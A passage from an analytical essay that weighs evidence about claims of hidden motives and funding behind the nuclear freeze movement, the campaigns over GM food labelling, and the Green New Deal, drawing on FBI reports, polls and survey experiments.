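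Anyone could check the dates, although Forsberg had an obvious interest in defending her campaign. Even Barron wrote that the idea of a freeze had come up in the United States two years earlier. Brezhnev had also proposed something different, a halt to new medium-range missiles in Europe. The claim that Kapralov worked for the KGB was harder to check, because Barron would not name the three intelligence or security services he gave as his sources. Even if Kapralov was a KGB officer, his presence at the conference did not show that he had organised it.

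A 1982 Senate speech in another Reagan Library folder also directed the charge at particular people. It cites Barron and ties the sponsors of Peace Links, a women's peace group, to the KGB.

### What the FBI found

In July 1982 the House intelligence committee held closed hearings on Soviet "active measures", such as covert propaganda, forgeries and the use of front groups. It published most of the testimony late that year. Edward O'Malley, who led the FBI's intelligence division, described real Soviet efforts to influence the American peace movement. The KGB secretly sent money to the Communist Party USA. Two of the party's longtime members had set up the US Peace Council in 1979 as a branch of the World Peace Council, the largest Soviet front organisation. Both councils helped to plan the June rally. KGB officers had also asked their contacts in the peace movement to report on meetings,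 help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets.

But O'Malley would not attribute the large turnout to any of these groups. He also thought the KGB had not manipulated the American movement "significantly", according to TIME's *The KGB*. In another report in March 1983, the FBI again described Soviet attempts to exploit the movement and wrote that the US Peace Council had played an important part in planning the rally. But it did not believe that the Soviets had a dominant role or that they "directly control or manipulate the movement", The Michigan Daily (1983) reported.

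Michael Myerson, one of the rally's organisers, headed the US Peace Council. Myerson (2022), in *Forty Years Ago, a Million People Descended on New York's Central Park*, writes that the Communist Party asked him to run the council, but that he was never an obedient member. His admission that the party asked him is easier to believe than his claim of independence, because it supports what his opponents said about him. The admission also shows that Reagan had not invented the communist presence at the rally.

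Reagan's aides thought the hearings vindicated him. A memo in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1983) describes his claim as a "careful and limited statement that there is influence". But Reagan had also said that foreign agents helped to create the movement, which the FBI's evidence did not support. The evidence did support a claim that Soviet agents and American communists tried to influence the movement and helped plan one large demonstration. Similarly, evidence that a foreign government has encouraged opposition to data centres does not show that it created the opposition.

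The committee's chairman, Edward Boland, concluded that the hearings had produced no evidence that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated the freeze movement. The Wall Street Journal disagreed in an editorial on 20 December 1982. It accepted that most supporters were sincere and that the movement would have existed without the communists, but thought the leaders were reckless to work with them. The FBI had heard that the US Peace Council tried to direct the rally's criticism at the United States instead of the Soviet Union. The newspaper suspected this had worked, because it saw no banners about the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan.

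This was a better argument than Barron's, since a small group on a planning committee can influence what a rally leaves out. But Americans protesting in New York had ordinary reasons to focus their criticism on their own government, and many non-communists in the coalition opposed American intervention abroad. The proposed freeze would also have applied to the Soviet Union.

A US government analysis of Soviet speeches and broadcasts, dated 23 November 1982, gives another reason to doubt that Moscow designed the campaign. Soviet leaders praised the movement and hoped it would encourage resistance to American policy, but they avoided endorsing its specific proposals. Brezhnev had offered to freeze the number of long-range weapons once talks began and to limit their modernisation, which fell short of a complete halt to testing and production. Soviet commentators also seemed surprised by the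 movement's strength in early 1982. The analysts used only public material, so they could have missed a secret operation. But if Moscow had invented the freeze, it would have had good reason to accept it in public, if only to embarrass Reagan.

### Votes and polls after the charge

The freeze campaign won its biggest public votes a few weeks after Barron's article and the Columbus speech. Referendums in ten states and 37 cities and counties let about 30% of American voters vote on a freeze in 1982, according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. On 2 November voters in eight states approved one, and only Arizona's voters rejected one. New Jersey's measure, for a "mutual" freeze, won in every county. The early accusations clearly did not destroy the campaign's support, although nobody can tell whether it would have won by more without them. The press conference, which drew much more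 attention to the charge, came nine days after the vote.

A poll for TIME on 8 and 9 December is the best evidence of the charge's effect. Of 1,019 registered voters, 39% agreed that people "duped" by foreign communists led the freeze movement. Only 32% considered it a genuine grass-roots movement, down from 38% in June. That six-point drop is slightly larger than the 4.5-point margin of error for comparisons with earlier polls.

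The charge may have caused that drop, but other opinions about defence changed even more. Between October and December, the share who thought the country already had enough nuclear weapons fell from 71% to 59%. Reagan had been campaigning for his military programme throughout, so he may have persuaded people that the country needed more weapons without persuading them that the KGB ran the opposition. The poll also has no earlier figure for the "duped" question, and some of the 39% had probably opposed the freeze before they heard the charge. Around seven in ten people still supported the freeze in national polls during 1983.

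That support depended heavily on whether people expected the Soviets to comply. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) discusses a Gallup poll in which evangelical Christians supported both Reagan and a freeze. The pollster James Bell explained that they treated the question as hypothetical and would welcome a freeze if the Soviets agreed to it and allowed on-site inspection, but did not expect that to happen. In November 1982, the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* argued that Americans opposed agreements that relied on the Soviets to police themselves. The foundation, a conservative think tank, was campaigning against the freeze, but its argument fits Bell's explanation.

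Opponents had a stronger objection than the charge of Soviet influence. Even if every supporter was an independent patriot, opponents could still ask how anyone would catch the Soviets cheating. Someone could consistently support a verified freeze and oppose an unverified one. *Public mood*, a 1984 analysis of polls, found similarly mixed opinions. Most Americans opposed communism but no longer thought they could win or survive a nuclear war, and they seemed ready for more ambitious arms agreements.

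A second comparison comes from the House of Representatives, which rejected an immediate freeze by 204 votes to 202 on 5 August 1982. In a March 1983 letter, now in the Reagan Library, an ally congratulated Leonard Holihan, the chairman of the Counter Freeze Committee, on stopping the movement "in its tracks" in the House with the information he had gathered about it. But the House had only delayed its decision, and on 4 May it passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The charge of Soviet influence had therefore not made the freeze too embarrassing to support, though the larger majority does not show that the charge had backfired, because the Democrats had gained 26 seats since the first vote.

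### Why the movement declined

The resolution the House passed in 1983 was weaker than Forsberg's proposal. Members had added a provision that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Less than a month after passing the resolution, the House voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile that a real freeze would have prevented. The previous December, Congress had refused to fund the missile's production, and Cockburn and Ridgeway credited the movement with that decision in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*. The Senate rejected the freeze resolution in October 1983.

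Politicians could support "a freeze" without supporting the same policy. The version the House preferred in August 1982 would have begun only after both countries had sharply cut their weapons to equal levels, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Reagan had endorsed a similar plan. The New Republic remarked that the question was no longer whether someone was for a freeze but which kind. Forsberg had united people around a precise demand, but by then the word "freeze" was popular enough for her opponents to use it too. Voters who did not read the resolutions might think both sides wanted what the campaign wanted.

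*Institutionalizing Dissent* (Meyer, 1993) explains the movement's end by how American political institutions handle dissent. Campaigners gained influence when members of Congress sponsored their resolutions, but those members then decided what the resolutions would say, and they also had elections to win and other bills to pass. Compromises with Congress can weaken a coalition because they satisfy its moderates first, leaving the others with a smaller campaign.

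The White House had been working against the campaign since the spring of 1982, when it set up a group of officials to regain control of the nuclear debate, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*. In March 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop a missile shield. It gave people frightened of nuclear war another policy to hope for, one that did not require trusting the Soviets.

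Reagan also changed his tone. Early in his presidency, officials had alarmed the public by talking about fighting a limited nuclear war, but in January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech calling for dialogue with the Soviet Union. Meyer's *Peace Protest and Policy* (1993) argues that government policy and the political situation help explain why antinuclear movements grow and shrink. That fits the freeze well, although the speech came too late to have started the decline in public fear. Powell found in survey data that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982. It was already falling when *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, drew a huge audience in November 1983. The opening of talks on long-range weapons in summer 1982 may have reassured some people earlier.

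These explanations fit the timing better than the charge of Soviet influence does. The charge was loudest in late 1982, months before the campaign won in the House, and the FBI had rejected its strongest form by the following spring. It may have discouraged some people from joining and forced organisers to spend time defending themselves, but no poll measured either effect. Some supporters probably left because they had got part of what they wanted. Meyer credits antinuclear campaigns over several decades with helping to limit nuclear testing, military spending and some weapons. Reagan himself signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles, which went further than a freeze would have.

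## The campaign against genetically modified food and disputes over who paid

Suspicions about the nuclear freeze campaign concerned a foreign government, but in the dispute over genetically modified (GM) food, each side suspected the other of serving companies. GM crops carry genes that scientists have inserted or altered directly, often so that the plants survive weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. Opponents kept most GM crops out of Europe but narrowly lost a vote in California on labelling GM food.

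### The groups and their reasons

*Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) traces opposition to GM food to the United States in the 1970s, although people often describe it as a European reaction to food scares. A few scientists, academics and activists began to object soon after two Californian biologists learned to splice genes in 1973. Many had campaigned against the Vietnam War or nuclear power, or had worked on world hunger. At first they worried mainly about laboratory workers' safety and the release of modified organisms. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on modified microorganisms, and the critics began to fear that companies would own seeds and that farmers would no longer be able to replant part of their harvest. They made more specific claims about food safety and ecology in the 1990s, as more data appeared and environmental scientists joined them.

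The alliance against genetically modified food came to include Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, consumer organisations, family-farm groups, the United Methodist Church and organic farming bodies such as Britain's Soil Association. According to Schurman and Munro, moral outrage held it together, although some members were angry about corporate greed and others about "playing god" with nature. One activist told them, "if people think it's about food, I don't think so", then talked about corporations owning genes.

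Schurman and Munro think the activists' arguments changed because the science, the law and the industry were changing. A critic like Andrew Ng might instead see a movement that tried one argument after another until something worked. Schurman and Munro rely heavily on interviews with the activists, who had reason to remember themselves as thoughtful. But the activists published books and went to court for about twenty years with hardly any public following, so they probably did not choose their arguments for popularity.

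People in the biotechnology industry were often sincere too. In *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies* (2010), Schurman and Munro describe industry scientists whose excitement spread to their managers, who then oversold the technology. In *Fighting for the Future of Food*, a review of their book on the subject, Messer adds that some of these scientists believed they were working to end world hunger.

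### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

European shoppers were initially willing to buy GM food. In the summer of 1996, a British tomato paste labelled "genetically altered" outsold all its competitors, according to Mohorčich's *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us about the Adoption* (2018). But the mad cow crisis had damaged trust in food safety that year, and Greenpeace soon had fifteen full-time campaigners working on GM crops. They blockaded ports where the American company Monsanto was bringing in unlabelled GM soya mixed with ordinary soya. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

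The campaigners pressured supermarkets as well as governments. When the British chain Iceland Foods dropped GM ingredients from its own-brand products, nearly every large European chain followed. Levidow and Bijman, in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry*, explain that own-brand labels had made retailers more vulnerable to their customers' worries. A few large chains dominated the market, competed on quality and could easily buy non-GM ingredients. Schurman, in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, considers the industry's structure a main reason the movement succeeded.

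Pressuring supermarkets also suited a broad coalition, because its members could refuse the same products without agreeing on a law. A shopper might fear allergies, a farmer might resent seed patents, and a Christian might think scientists were playing God.

Governments then stopped approving new GM products without formally deciding to. Activists supplied scientific papers to sympathetic countries such as Austria and Denmark, which objected to applications or asked for more data. By Mohorčich's account, these requests had halted the approval system by 1998. One activist recalled that the companies' applications were sketchy and easy to criticise.

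The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's halt on approving genetically modified (GM) products at the World Trade Organization in 2003. The United States said the halt began in October 1998. The WTO panel found that one was in effect between June 1999 and August 2003, according to the US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. Five member states, the European Commission or both had prevented approvals through their actions or failure to act, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental agreements. The Commission called the ruling obsolete because the EU had since taken decisions on ten GM products (CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*).

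Politicians had said the halt would last until new legislation restored public confidence, according to Murphy and Levidow in *Introduction*. It ended in 2004, but by 2018 European farmers could still legally grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain. Other campaigns may find this success hard to copy. *Consumer Activism, EU Institutions and Global Markets* attributes it to peculiar circumstances and expects changes in farm markets to revive tensions within the movement.

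### Proposition 37 in California

In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on many GM foods and banned companies from calling them "natural". The full text, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 37, Mandatory Labeling of Genetically Engineered Food Initiative (2012)*, mentions toxins in food, heavier use of weedkillers, religious diets and the danger that GM crops will contaminate organic farms. Nearly every part of the coalition could find a reason there to support it.

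Supporters relied mainly on the right to know. They argued that more than forty countries already required labels, that labels cost nothing and that no long-term study had proved GM food safe. Opponents replied that the American Medical Association saw no scientific justification for special labels, and that the measure would cost an average family hundreds of dollars a year. They also mocked its exemptions, which covered cow's milk but not soy milk, and warned that people could sue grocers without showing any harm. Some newspapers favoured labelling but opposed this measure. The *Contra Costa Times* wrote that it would have supported a simple labelling law.

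Opponents of California's Proposition 37 raised $44.4 million and supporters raised $10.6 million (McFadden and Lusk, *Effects of Cost and Campaign Advertising on Support for California's Proposition 37*, 2013). Monsanto gave the most, $8.1 million, followed by the chemical company DuPont with $5.4 million (PotatoPro, *No GM Food Labeling*, 2012). Support fell quickly once the advertisements began. The polls below come from Ballotpedia, except for one from the Los Angeles Times article *Prop. 37 is in dead heat amid ad blitz*.

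| Poll or vote in 2012 | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| USC Dornsife/Los Angeles Times, 17–23 September | 61% | 25% |
| California Business Roundtable, 7–10 October | 48% | 40% |
| USC Dornsife/Los Angeles Times, October | 44% | 42% |
| California Business Roundtable, 21–28 October | 39% | 51% |
| Result, 6 November | 48.6% | 51.4% |

The two pollsters used different samples, but each found that support fell steeply between its first poll and its second. Michele Simon, a paid spokesperson for the Yes campaign, blamed "Lies, Dirty Tricks, and $45 million". *Why Did Proposition 37 Fail* (Food Safety News, 2012) argued that she had overlooked the campaign's own mistakes and flaws in the measure.

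McFadden and Lusk's experiment supports part of both explanations. In late September they surveyed 1,003 Californians, of whom 756 (75%) planned to vote yes. They asked these supporters whether they would still vote yes if the measure raised food costs by a percentage that varied at random up to 25%, and 388 said they would. Then they showed each participant one of two real television advertisements and asked again how they would vote.

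The No advertisement attacked the exemptions. Of the 503 people who saw it, 95 switched from yes to no and 16 switched the other way, a net loss for the Yes side of about 16 percentage points. The Yes advertisement focused on motives, recalling the tobacco industry's deceptions and suggesting that people should not trust Monsanto either. Of the 500 people who saw it, 36 switched to yes and 38 to no.

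The Yes advertisement, which accused the companies, therefore won no votes overall, while the No advertisement, which criticized the measure, won many. The comparison is a little unfair to the Yes side, which started with most of the voters and so had fewer to convert. The Yes advertisement won over 36 of 119 opponents (30%), and the No advertisement won over 95 of 375 supporters (25%). But the Yes advertisement also lost supporters, perhaps because the researchers had just asked them about food prices. The experiment tested only one advertisement from each side, so it cannot show that attacks on motives generally fail.

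In *GM Labeling Regulation by Plebiscite*, Bovay and Alston (2016) found that support for Democrats was the main predictor of how each precinct voted.

### Organic companies and industry-funded academics

Opponents of Proposition 37 also questioned its supporters' motives. In the official voter guide, they described the measure as full of "special-interest exemptions", some for products made by companies funding the Yes campaign. They also pointed out that a lawyer who specialised in suing businesses had written the measure. The *San Diego Union-Tribune* objected that the leading donor seemed likely to profit if it passed. One large donor was Joseph Mercola, who sells dietary supplements and natural health products online.

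Some of this was true. The text exempted certified organic food, let people sue without proving damage and allowed courts to award them legal fees. The organic exemption had an innocent reason, since organic farmers may not use GM seed anyway, but it did give organic companies an advantage, because other sellers of non-GM food would have needed a sworn statement from their suppliers or an independent test. The organic industry's interest was also stated openly in the measure's opening findings, which mentioned the harm that contamination from GM crops could do to it. Organic companies were Yandle's bootleggers because they stood to profit, although many of them may also have supported the measure on moral grounds, like his Baptists.

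The organic industry was also divided. In *Monsanto Throws GMO Victory Party in California* (2012), the Cornucopia Institute complained that the owners of well-known organic and natural brands had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to defeat the measure. Dean Foods owned Horizon Organic, Kellogg owned Kashi and General Mills owned Cascadian Farm, but all three also sold conventional food. The institute campaigns for organic farming, so it had its own reason to expose them.

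The best-known revelations about academics came in 2015. Gary Ruskin, who had managed the Yes campaign, had since co-founded US Right to Know with money from the Organic Consumers Association. US Right to Know used public-records laws to request the emails of university scientists who defended GM crops. The emails showed that Monsanto had given the University of Florida $25,000 for a biotechnology education programme run by Kevin Folta, a plant scientist there. Folta had presented himself as independent of Monsanto, but in one email he promised the company a good return on its investment. Journalists also reported at the time that organic food companies had funded the work of Charles Benbrook, a critic of GM crops at Washington State University.

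The emails showed that Folta had a financial tie his audiences should have known about, but not that he had falsified research or changed a result for Monsanto. The tie gave his listeners a reason to discount anything they had accepted on his word alone, but little reason to discount other people's safety studies, just as Benbrook's funding did not refute his data.

None of the research on Proposition 37 or on moral opposition to GM food measured how these disclosures affected trust. The closest evidence is the failure of the Yes advertisement, but it attacked companies rather than scientists and ran three years before the emails came out.

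### People who say no benefit would change their minds

Campaigners mostly argued about health, but some of their supporters may have had a deeper objection. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott et al., 2016) reports a summer 2013 survey of Americans about genetically engineering plants and animals. Of the 803 people the researchers could classify, 64% opposed it, and 71% of those opponents agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers called those who agreed moral absolutists, people who reject an action whatever its consequences.

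The absolutists also felt more disgust when they imagined someone eating a GM tomato. In a pilot study, some people rated ten arguments for GM food, including the prevention of blindness and hunger, before answering. Of this group, 29% were absolutists, compared with 35% of those who answered first, a difference that could be due to chance.

Perceived risk still predicted support for restrictions much more strongly than disgust did, with standardised coefficients of 0.55 and 0.12. *No Absolutism Here* (2016), a critical reply, concluded that these people were worried about harm after all. Scott et al. point out that disgust may make food seem riskier, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

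A more serious criticism is that the question asks people to imagine that the risks are minor, and someone convinced that GM food causes cancer may ignore that condition. They would then look like an absolutist even though their objection was entirely about health. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five studies of this problem. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not validly answer it, absolutism fell almost to zero. Most opponents would welcome GM food in an imagined world where it was safe and useful.

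The original researchers still hold their view. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) surveyed 1,599 people in three countries and found that 93% of opponents in France, 87% in Germany and 81% in the United States said they would want a ban regardless of risks and benefits. These people were also less willing to eat GM food and more willing to campaign against it. That suggests strong conviction, but someone who strongly believed the food was dangerous would probably answer the same way. The high percentages are therefore weak evidence that most opponents would still object if they were convinced the food was safe.

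Even absolutists may be open to some arguments. In a 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, the same team reported that people who oppose genetically engineered food on moral grounds respond specifically to arguments that address their moral objection.

Someone whose deeper objection to a food is moral can still be sincere when they talk about health. They may believe the food is both unnatural and unsafe, and the first belief may have led to the second. People who object to patents can also worry about safety, so the activist who said the issue was not about food was not admitting to a pretext.

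People's deeper reasons for opposing the crops affect what would settle the dispute. More safety tests might satisfy a worried parent, but not someone who thinks companies should never own genes. Campaigners who ask only for tests but intend to oppose the crops whatever the results should tell officials so. A label can help people with either objection, because it lets them avoid the food without having to prove that it is harmful.

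### Scientific opinion, markets and the 2016 law

Most scientists disagree with the movement's health claims. In a Pew survey that Scott et al. cite, 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. The gap was wider than for any other subject in the survey, including climate change and evolution. Scientists' views on safety are evidence against the campaign's most alarming claims, though they do not settle who should own seeds.

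The movement still influenced markets. According to Messer, Monsanto abandoned GM potatoes and wheat in the United States because food processors and farmers feared losing customers at home and abroad. The Nation's *The Politics of Food* recounts that in 1999 the company's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, apologised to Greenpeace for enthusiasm that people could have taken for "condescension or indeed arrogance". But the campaigns hardly affected crops that Americans eat mostly as processed ingredients or feed to animals. By 2006 almost 90% of American soya was genetically modified.

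Labelling campaigners also got a national law less than four years after they lost in California. In July 2016 Congress required food companies to disclose GM ingredients, but let them use a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone. The law also overrode state labelling rules, including Vermont's, which had taken effect that month. Much of the food industry had wanted a single national standard, while many labelling campaigners opposed the bill because a printed statement would have been easier to notice. Shoppers who wanted to avoid GM food gained some information, but the law did not address objections to companies patenting seeds.

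## Climate coalitions and the charge of a wider political agenda

Critics of climate campaigns say the organisers use global warming as a cover for redesigning the economy. In the United States, they usually target the Green New Deal, a 2019 proposal to cut greenhouse gas emissions, create jobs and reduce inequality. Researchers have tested whether adding economic aims to climate policy wins or loses support. Voters in Washington State have rejected both a narrow climate measure and a broad one.

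### The "watermelon" label

"Watermelon" is an insult for an environmentalist who is supposedly green on the outside and red, or socialist, on the inside. The Berggruen Institute traces it to the 1970s and 1980s, when people used it about European Green parties. Some Green leaders, such as Daniel Cohn-Bendit, had been prominent in left-wing student movements. Popik's *Watermelon (green on the outside, red on the inside)* collects several uses against environmentalists from 1990. A Townhall opinion column still used the label in 2019, under the headline *Watermelons Use Green New Deal, Paris Treaty to Impose Socialism*.

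The label can mean either that environmentalists do not care about the climate and use it as a pretext, or that they do care but their politics make them too quick to believe bad news about capitalism. Reason (2017) is closer to the second view, arguing that many socialists turned green in the 1990s because they needed a new theory of how capitalism would destroy itself. It cites the activist Naomi Klein, who has called climate science "the most powerful argument against unfettered capitalism".

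Klein is a poor example of a "watermelon" because the insult is meant for people who hide their politics, and she states hers publicly. Her politics are a reason to check how she selects evidence, especially when she moves from warming to what should replace capitalism. But they don't affect the reliability of the temperature records, which other people collected.

### Chakrabarti's remark

Critics' best evidence of a wider agenda is a remark by Saikat Chakrabarti, who helped write the Green New Deal as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff. In May 2019 he met Sam Ricketts, the climate director for Jay Inslee, the governor of Washington State, who was running for president mainly on climate change. A Washington Post reporter was present, and the resulting profile, reprinted by News India Times as *How Indian-American Saikat Chakrabarti became AOC's chief of change*, quotes Chakrabarti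 as saying that the Green New Deal "wasn't originally a climate thing at all". He asked whether Inslee's team thought of it as one, and said that his own side saw it as a "how-do-you-change-the-entire-economy thing".

PJ Media's *THE MAN WHO BROUGHT YOU THE WAR ON FARTING COWS AND AIRPLANES* quotes the conservative commentator John Noonan, who called this an admission that climate change was "a stalking horse for ambitious economic restructuring". He linked it to sceptics' belief that people exaggerate the threat for political ends.

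Ricketts replied that the plan was "dual", meaning that it dealt with the climate and also built a fairer economy. According to the profile, Chakrabarti liked this answer but added that Inslee's plans were not big enough. The Washington Examiner mistakenly attributed Ricketts's reply to Chakrabarti. This made Chakrabarti sound more concerned about the climate than his own words did, so it did little to help the case against him.

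The remark suggests that economic change came first for Chakrabarti. Elsewhere in the profile he calls climate change "an existential threat" but seems more troubled that life is getting worse for many people while society progresses. The remark was informative for anyone who had assumed that all the plan's authors were mainly climate campaigners.

But the Green New Deal's sponsors never hid their aim of changing the entire economy. Ocasio-Cortez had introduced the resolution on 7 February 2019, three months before the conversation. *H. Res. 109* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019) starts with scientific findings about warming, then describes stagnant wages, income inequality and poor access to health care and housing as related crises. Its goals include net-zero emissions, millions of well-paid jobs and justice for groups that have suffered oppression. It calls for a national mobilisation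 on a scale not seen since the Second World War and the New Deal.

The resolution openly sought both to cut emissions and to raise wages, so neither goal was a pretext for the other. Noonan would have had grounds to allege a pretext if the resolution had mentioned only emissions while its sponsors privately planned to raise wages. Even then, the deception would have concerned their motives and not the danger of warming, for which the resolution cites a United Nations scientific panel and a US government assessment.

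Chakrabarti later gave a fuller account to Noahpinion, in *Saikat Chakrabarti, creator of the Green New Deal*. He said the plan was meant to make presidential candidates compete to offer the most ambitious climate plan, and to end the habit of treating climate action as a sacrifice of jobs. His model was the American war effort of the 1940s, which both defeated fascism and ended the Depression. By then he had an obvious reason to stress the climate, so this account is weaker evidence of his original motives than his earlier unguarded remark. It is still good evidence of how one person could see the two aims as fitting together.

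Critics have a better objection that does not depend on anyone's motives. If a bill combines solar panels with health care, a voter who wants only the solar panels has to accept both or neither. Nat Purser made the same complaint about the conditions in the Sanders data-centre bill. Supporters of a combined climate bill can answer this objection by showing that the economic measures help cut emissions, or that the climate measures could not pass without them.

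### Bargaining over the resolution

The Green New Deal's sponsors made concessions to hold their coalition together. According to The Intercept's *The Rise and Rollout of AOC's Green New Deal* (2023), the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, coordinated weeks of talks with unions, environmental organisations and civil rights groups. A week before the launch, an official of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, objected to carbon taxes and to carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from smokestacks or the air and buries it. The NAACP thought carbon taxes put too much of the burden on Black communities, and that companies would use carbon capture as an excuse to keep burning coal near them. The sponsors took out a line that hinted at carbon pricing.

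Everyone in the talks knew that the NAACP received significant support from fossil-fuel companies. That could explain why it opposed a carbon tax, but not why it opposed carbon capture, which would let those companies stay in business.

Unions were harder to satisfy, and had already split over pipelines, as they later did over data centres. In 2012 the Laborers' union left the BlueGreen Alliance, a partnership of unions and environmental groups, because some other members opposed the Keystone XL oil pipeline. The AFL-CIO criticised an early draft of the Green New Deal for threatening pipeline and fossil-fuel jobs. Sean McGarvey, who led the federation of building trades unions, said that oil and gas work paid middle-class wages and that renewable energy work still did not.

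The final resolution left room for carbon capture and nuclear power, and the AFL-CIO prepared a supportive statement. Then Politico reported that the plan would not call for an end to fossil fuels, which angered activists on the left. In response, Ocasio-Cortez's staff hurriedly wrote a list of questions and answers that went further than the resolution. The list called new nuclear plants and fossil-fuel infrastructure unnecessary and joked about "farting cows". The AFL-CIO withdrew its statement and issued a sceptical one.

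Evan Weber of Sunrise, who helped negotiate the text, called this one of his biggest political regrets. The vague wording had let unions and opponents of fossil fuels support the same resolution, and the staff's explanation of what it meant drove one of them away. In Critch's terms, the alliance was partly conflationary. Weber said they had become overconfident and thought they could "appease everyone".

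### Experiments on bundled climate policies

In a 2020 study of 2,476 Americans, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes tested whether social and economic measures make climate policy more popular. They used conjoint experiments, in which participants judge packages whose contents vary at random. Suppose 58% of people support packages with a job guarantee and 50% support packages without one. Since everything else in the packages varies at random, the guarantee must have added about eight points. The researchers estimated the effects of 40 climate, social and economic policies this way.

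Public support for climate action rose when it was combined with affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee. A job guarantee, retraining for fossil-fuel workers and unionised clean-energy jobs added 6 to 14 percentage points, according to Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*. Combining the policies worked particularly well among people of colour, according to a summary from Auburn University. The gains came from Democrats, and support among Republicans did not fall.

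A later experiment was less encouraging. In *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,521 American adults, half liberal and half conservative, in August and September 2021. One group rated four climate policies on their own: a carbon tax with the money returned to taxpayers, research funding, tax incentives for renewable energy and a clean-electricity requirement. The other groups saw each policy paired with something else. Ratings ran from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support), and the last column compares people at the liberal and conservative ends of the spectrum.

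| What participants saw | Change in average support | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Climate policies alone | – | 0.27 |
| With economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| With infrastructure repairs | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| With social justice measures | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| With a pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 | 0.13 |

None of the additions raised support. The pause on regulations was supposed to attract conservatives but did not. It lowered support among liberals, which halved the gap between the two sides. The social justice measures, such as reserving a quarter of infrastructure contracts for businesses owned by women or minorities, put off many conservatives without winning over more liberals. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to the part of a package they dislike than to the part they like.

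The two studies differ most on social justice, since Bergquist and colleagues reported that packages addressing racial injustice were also more popular. The specific measures may matter, because a commission to monitor how policies affect minorities offers most voters nothing they would notice, whereas a higher minimum wage raises people's incomes. But the redistribution group in the later study saw proposals for higher taxes on the rich, monthly cash payments, a public health insurance option and help for unions, and these had no effect either. The safest reading is that economic measures rarely hurt a climate policy and sometimes help it, while measures that appeal strongly to one political side can lose more support than they gain.

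More recent work supports the economic approach. *Climate change mitigation and workers' interests* found that arguments for a Green New Deal increased support, and that arguments about people's security worked best overall. The study tested reasons for a policy rather than added provisions, so it is more relevant to campaigners choosing what to say than to legislators drafting a bill.

### How Republicans turned against the Green New Deal

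In December 2018, two months before the Green New Deal resolution, 82% of American voters polled had never heard of the plan. When pollsters described it to them, 64% of Republican voters supported it, according to Grist. *Politics & Global Warming* (2020), from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, put Republican support at 48% in April 2020, compared with 95% among Democrats.

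Most of the drop in Republican support for the Green New Deal happened quickly. In *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal*, Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019) treated the plan's four-month rise from obscurity to national prominence as a natural experiment. They found that opinion split because Republicans' support fell, and that the fall was associated with greater familiarity with the plan and with exposure to conservative media. Courthouse News called this a "Fox News effect". But people choose whether to watch Fox News, and its regular viewers may have been readier than other Republicans to reject the plan once they learned who was behind it. The plan's mishandled launch also fell within those four months, so conservative media had real blunders to report.

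Two studies of climate packages with economic measures made different comparisons, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Bergquist and colleagues compared packages with and without certain measures and found that economic ones made climate policy more popular. Gustafson and colleagues found that the best-known package of this kind lost many supporters, but they followed only that package over time and had no narrower climate plan to compare it with.

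Suppose a narrow climate bill starts with 50% support and a bundled one with 58%. If a partisan fight lowers support for each by 12 points, they end up at 38% and 46%, so bundling has still helped even though the bundled bill lost many supporters. If the bundled bill attracts fiercer attacks and loses 22 points, it ends up at 36%, below the narrow bill's 38%, and bundling has hurt. Neither study measured which of these happens.

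Survey experiments also differ from real campaigns because participants judge a list of policies, while voters judge a proposal with a famous sponsor. McConnell, who studied rural voters' opinions of bundled climate policy, notes that the phrase "Green New Deal" may have become a partisan cue. If so, a Republican could support unionised clean-energy jobs in an experiment but oppose them under that name. Benegal and Green, in *Cost sensitivity, partisan cues, and support for the Green New Deal*, similarly suggest that partisans may care more about who proposed a policy than about what it costs.

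Some of the plan's policies survived without its name. The Intercept (2026) notes that elements of the plan later entered the Inflation Reduction Act, President Joe Biden's 2022 law that put $369 billion into fighting climate change. The act passed without a single Republican vote, so the partisan split remained.

### Washington State's two carbon votes

Washington State voters considered a narrow carbon price in 2016 and a broad one in 2018. According to Ballotpedia's *Washington Carbon Emission Tax (2016)*, Initiative 732, the narrow one, would have taxed fossil fuels and cut the state sales tax. It was meant to be revenue-neutral, meaning the state would return whatever the new tax raised through tax cuts. Supporters hoped a tax that did not make the government bigger would appeal to conservatives.

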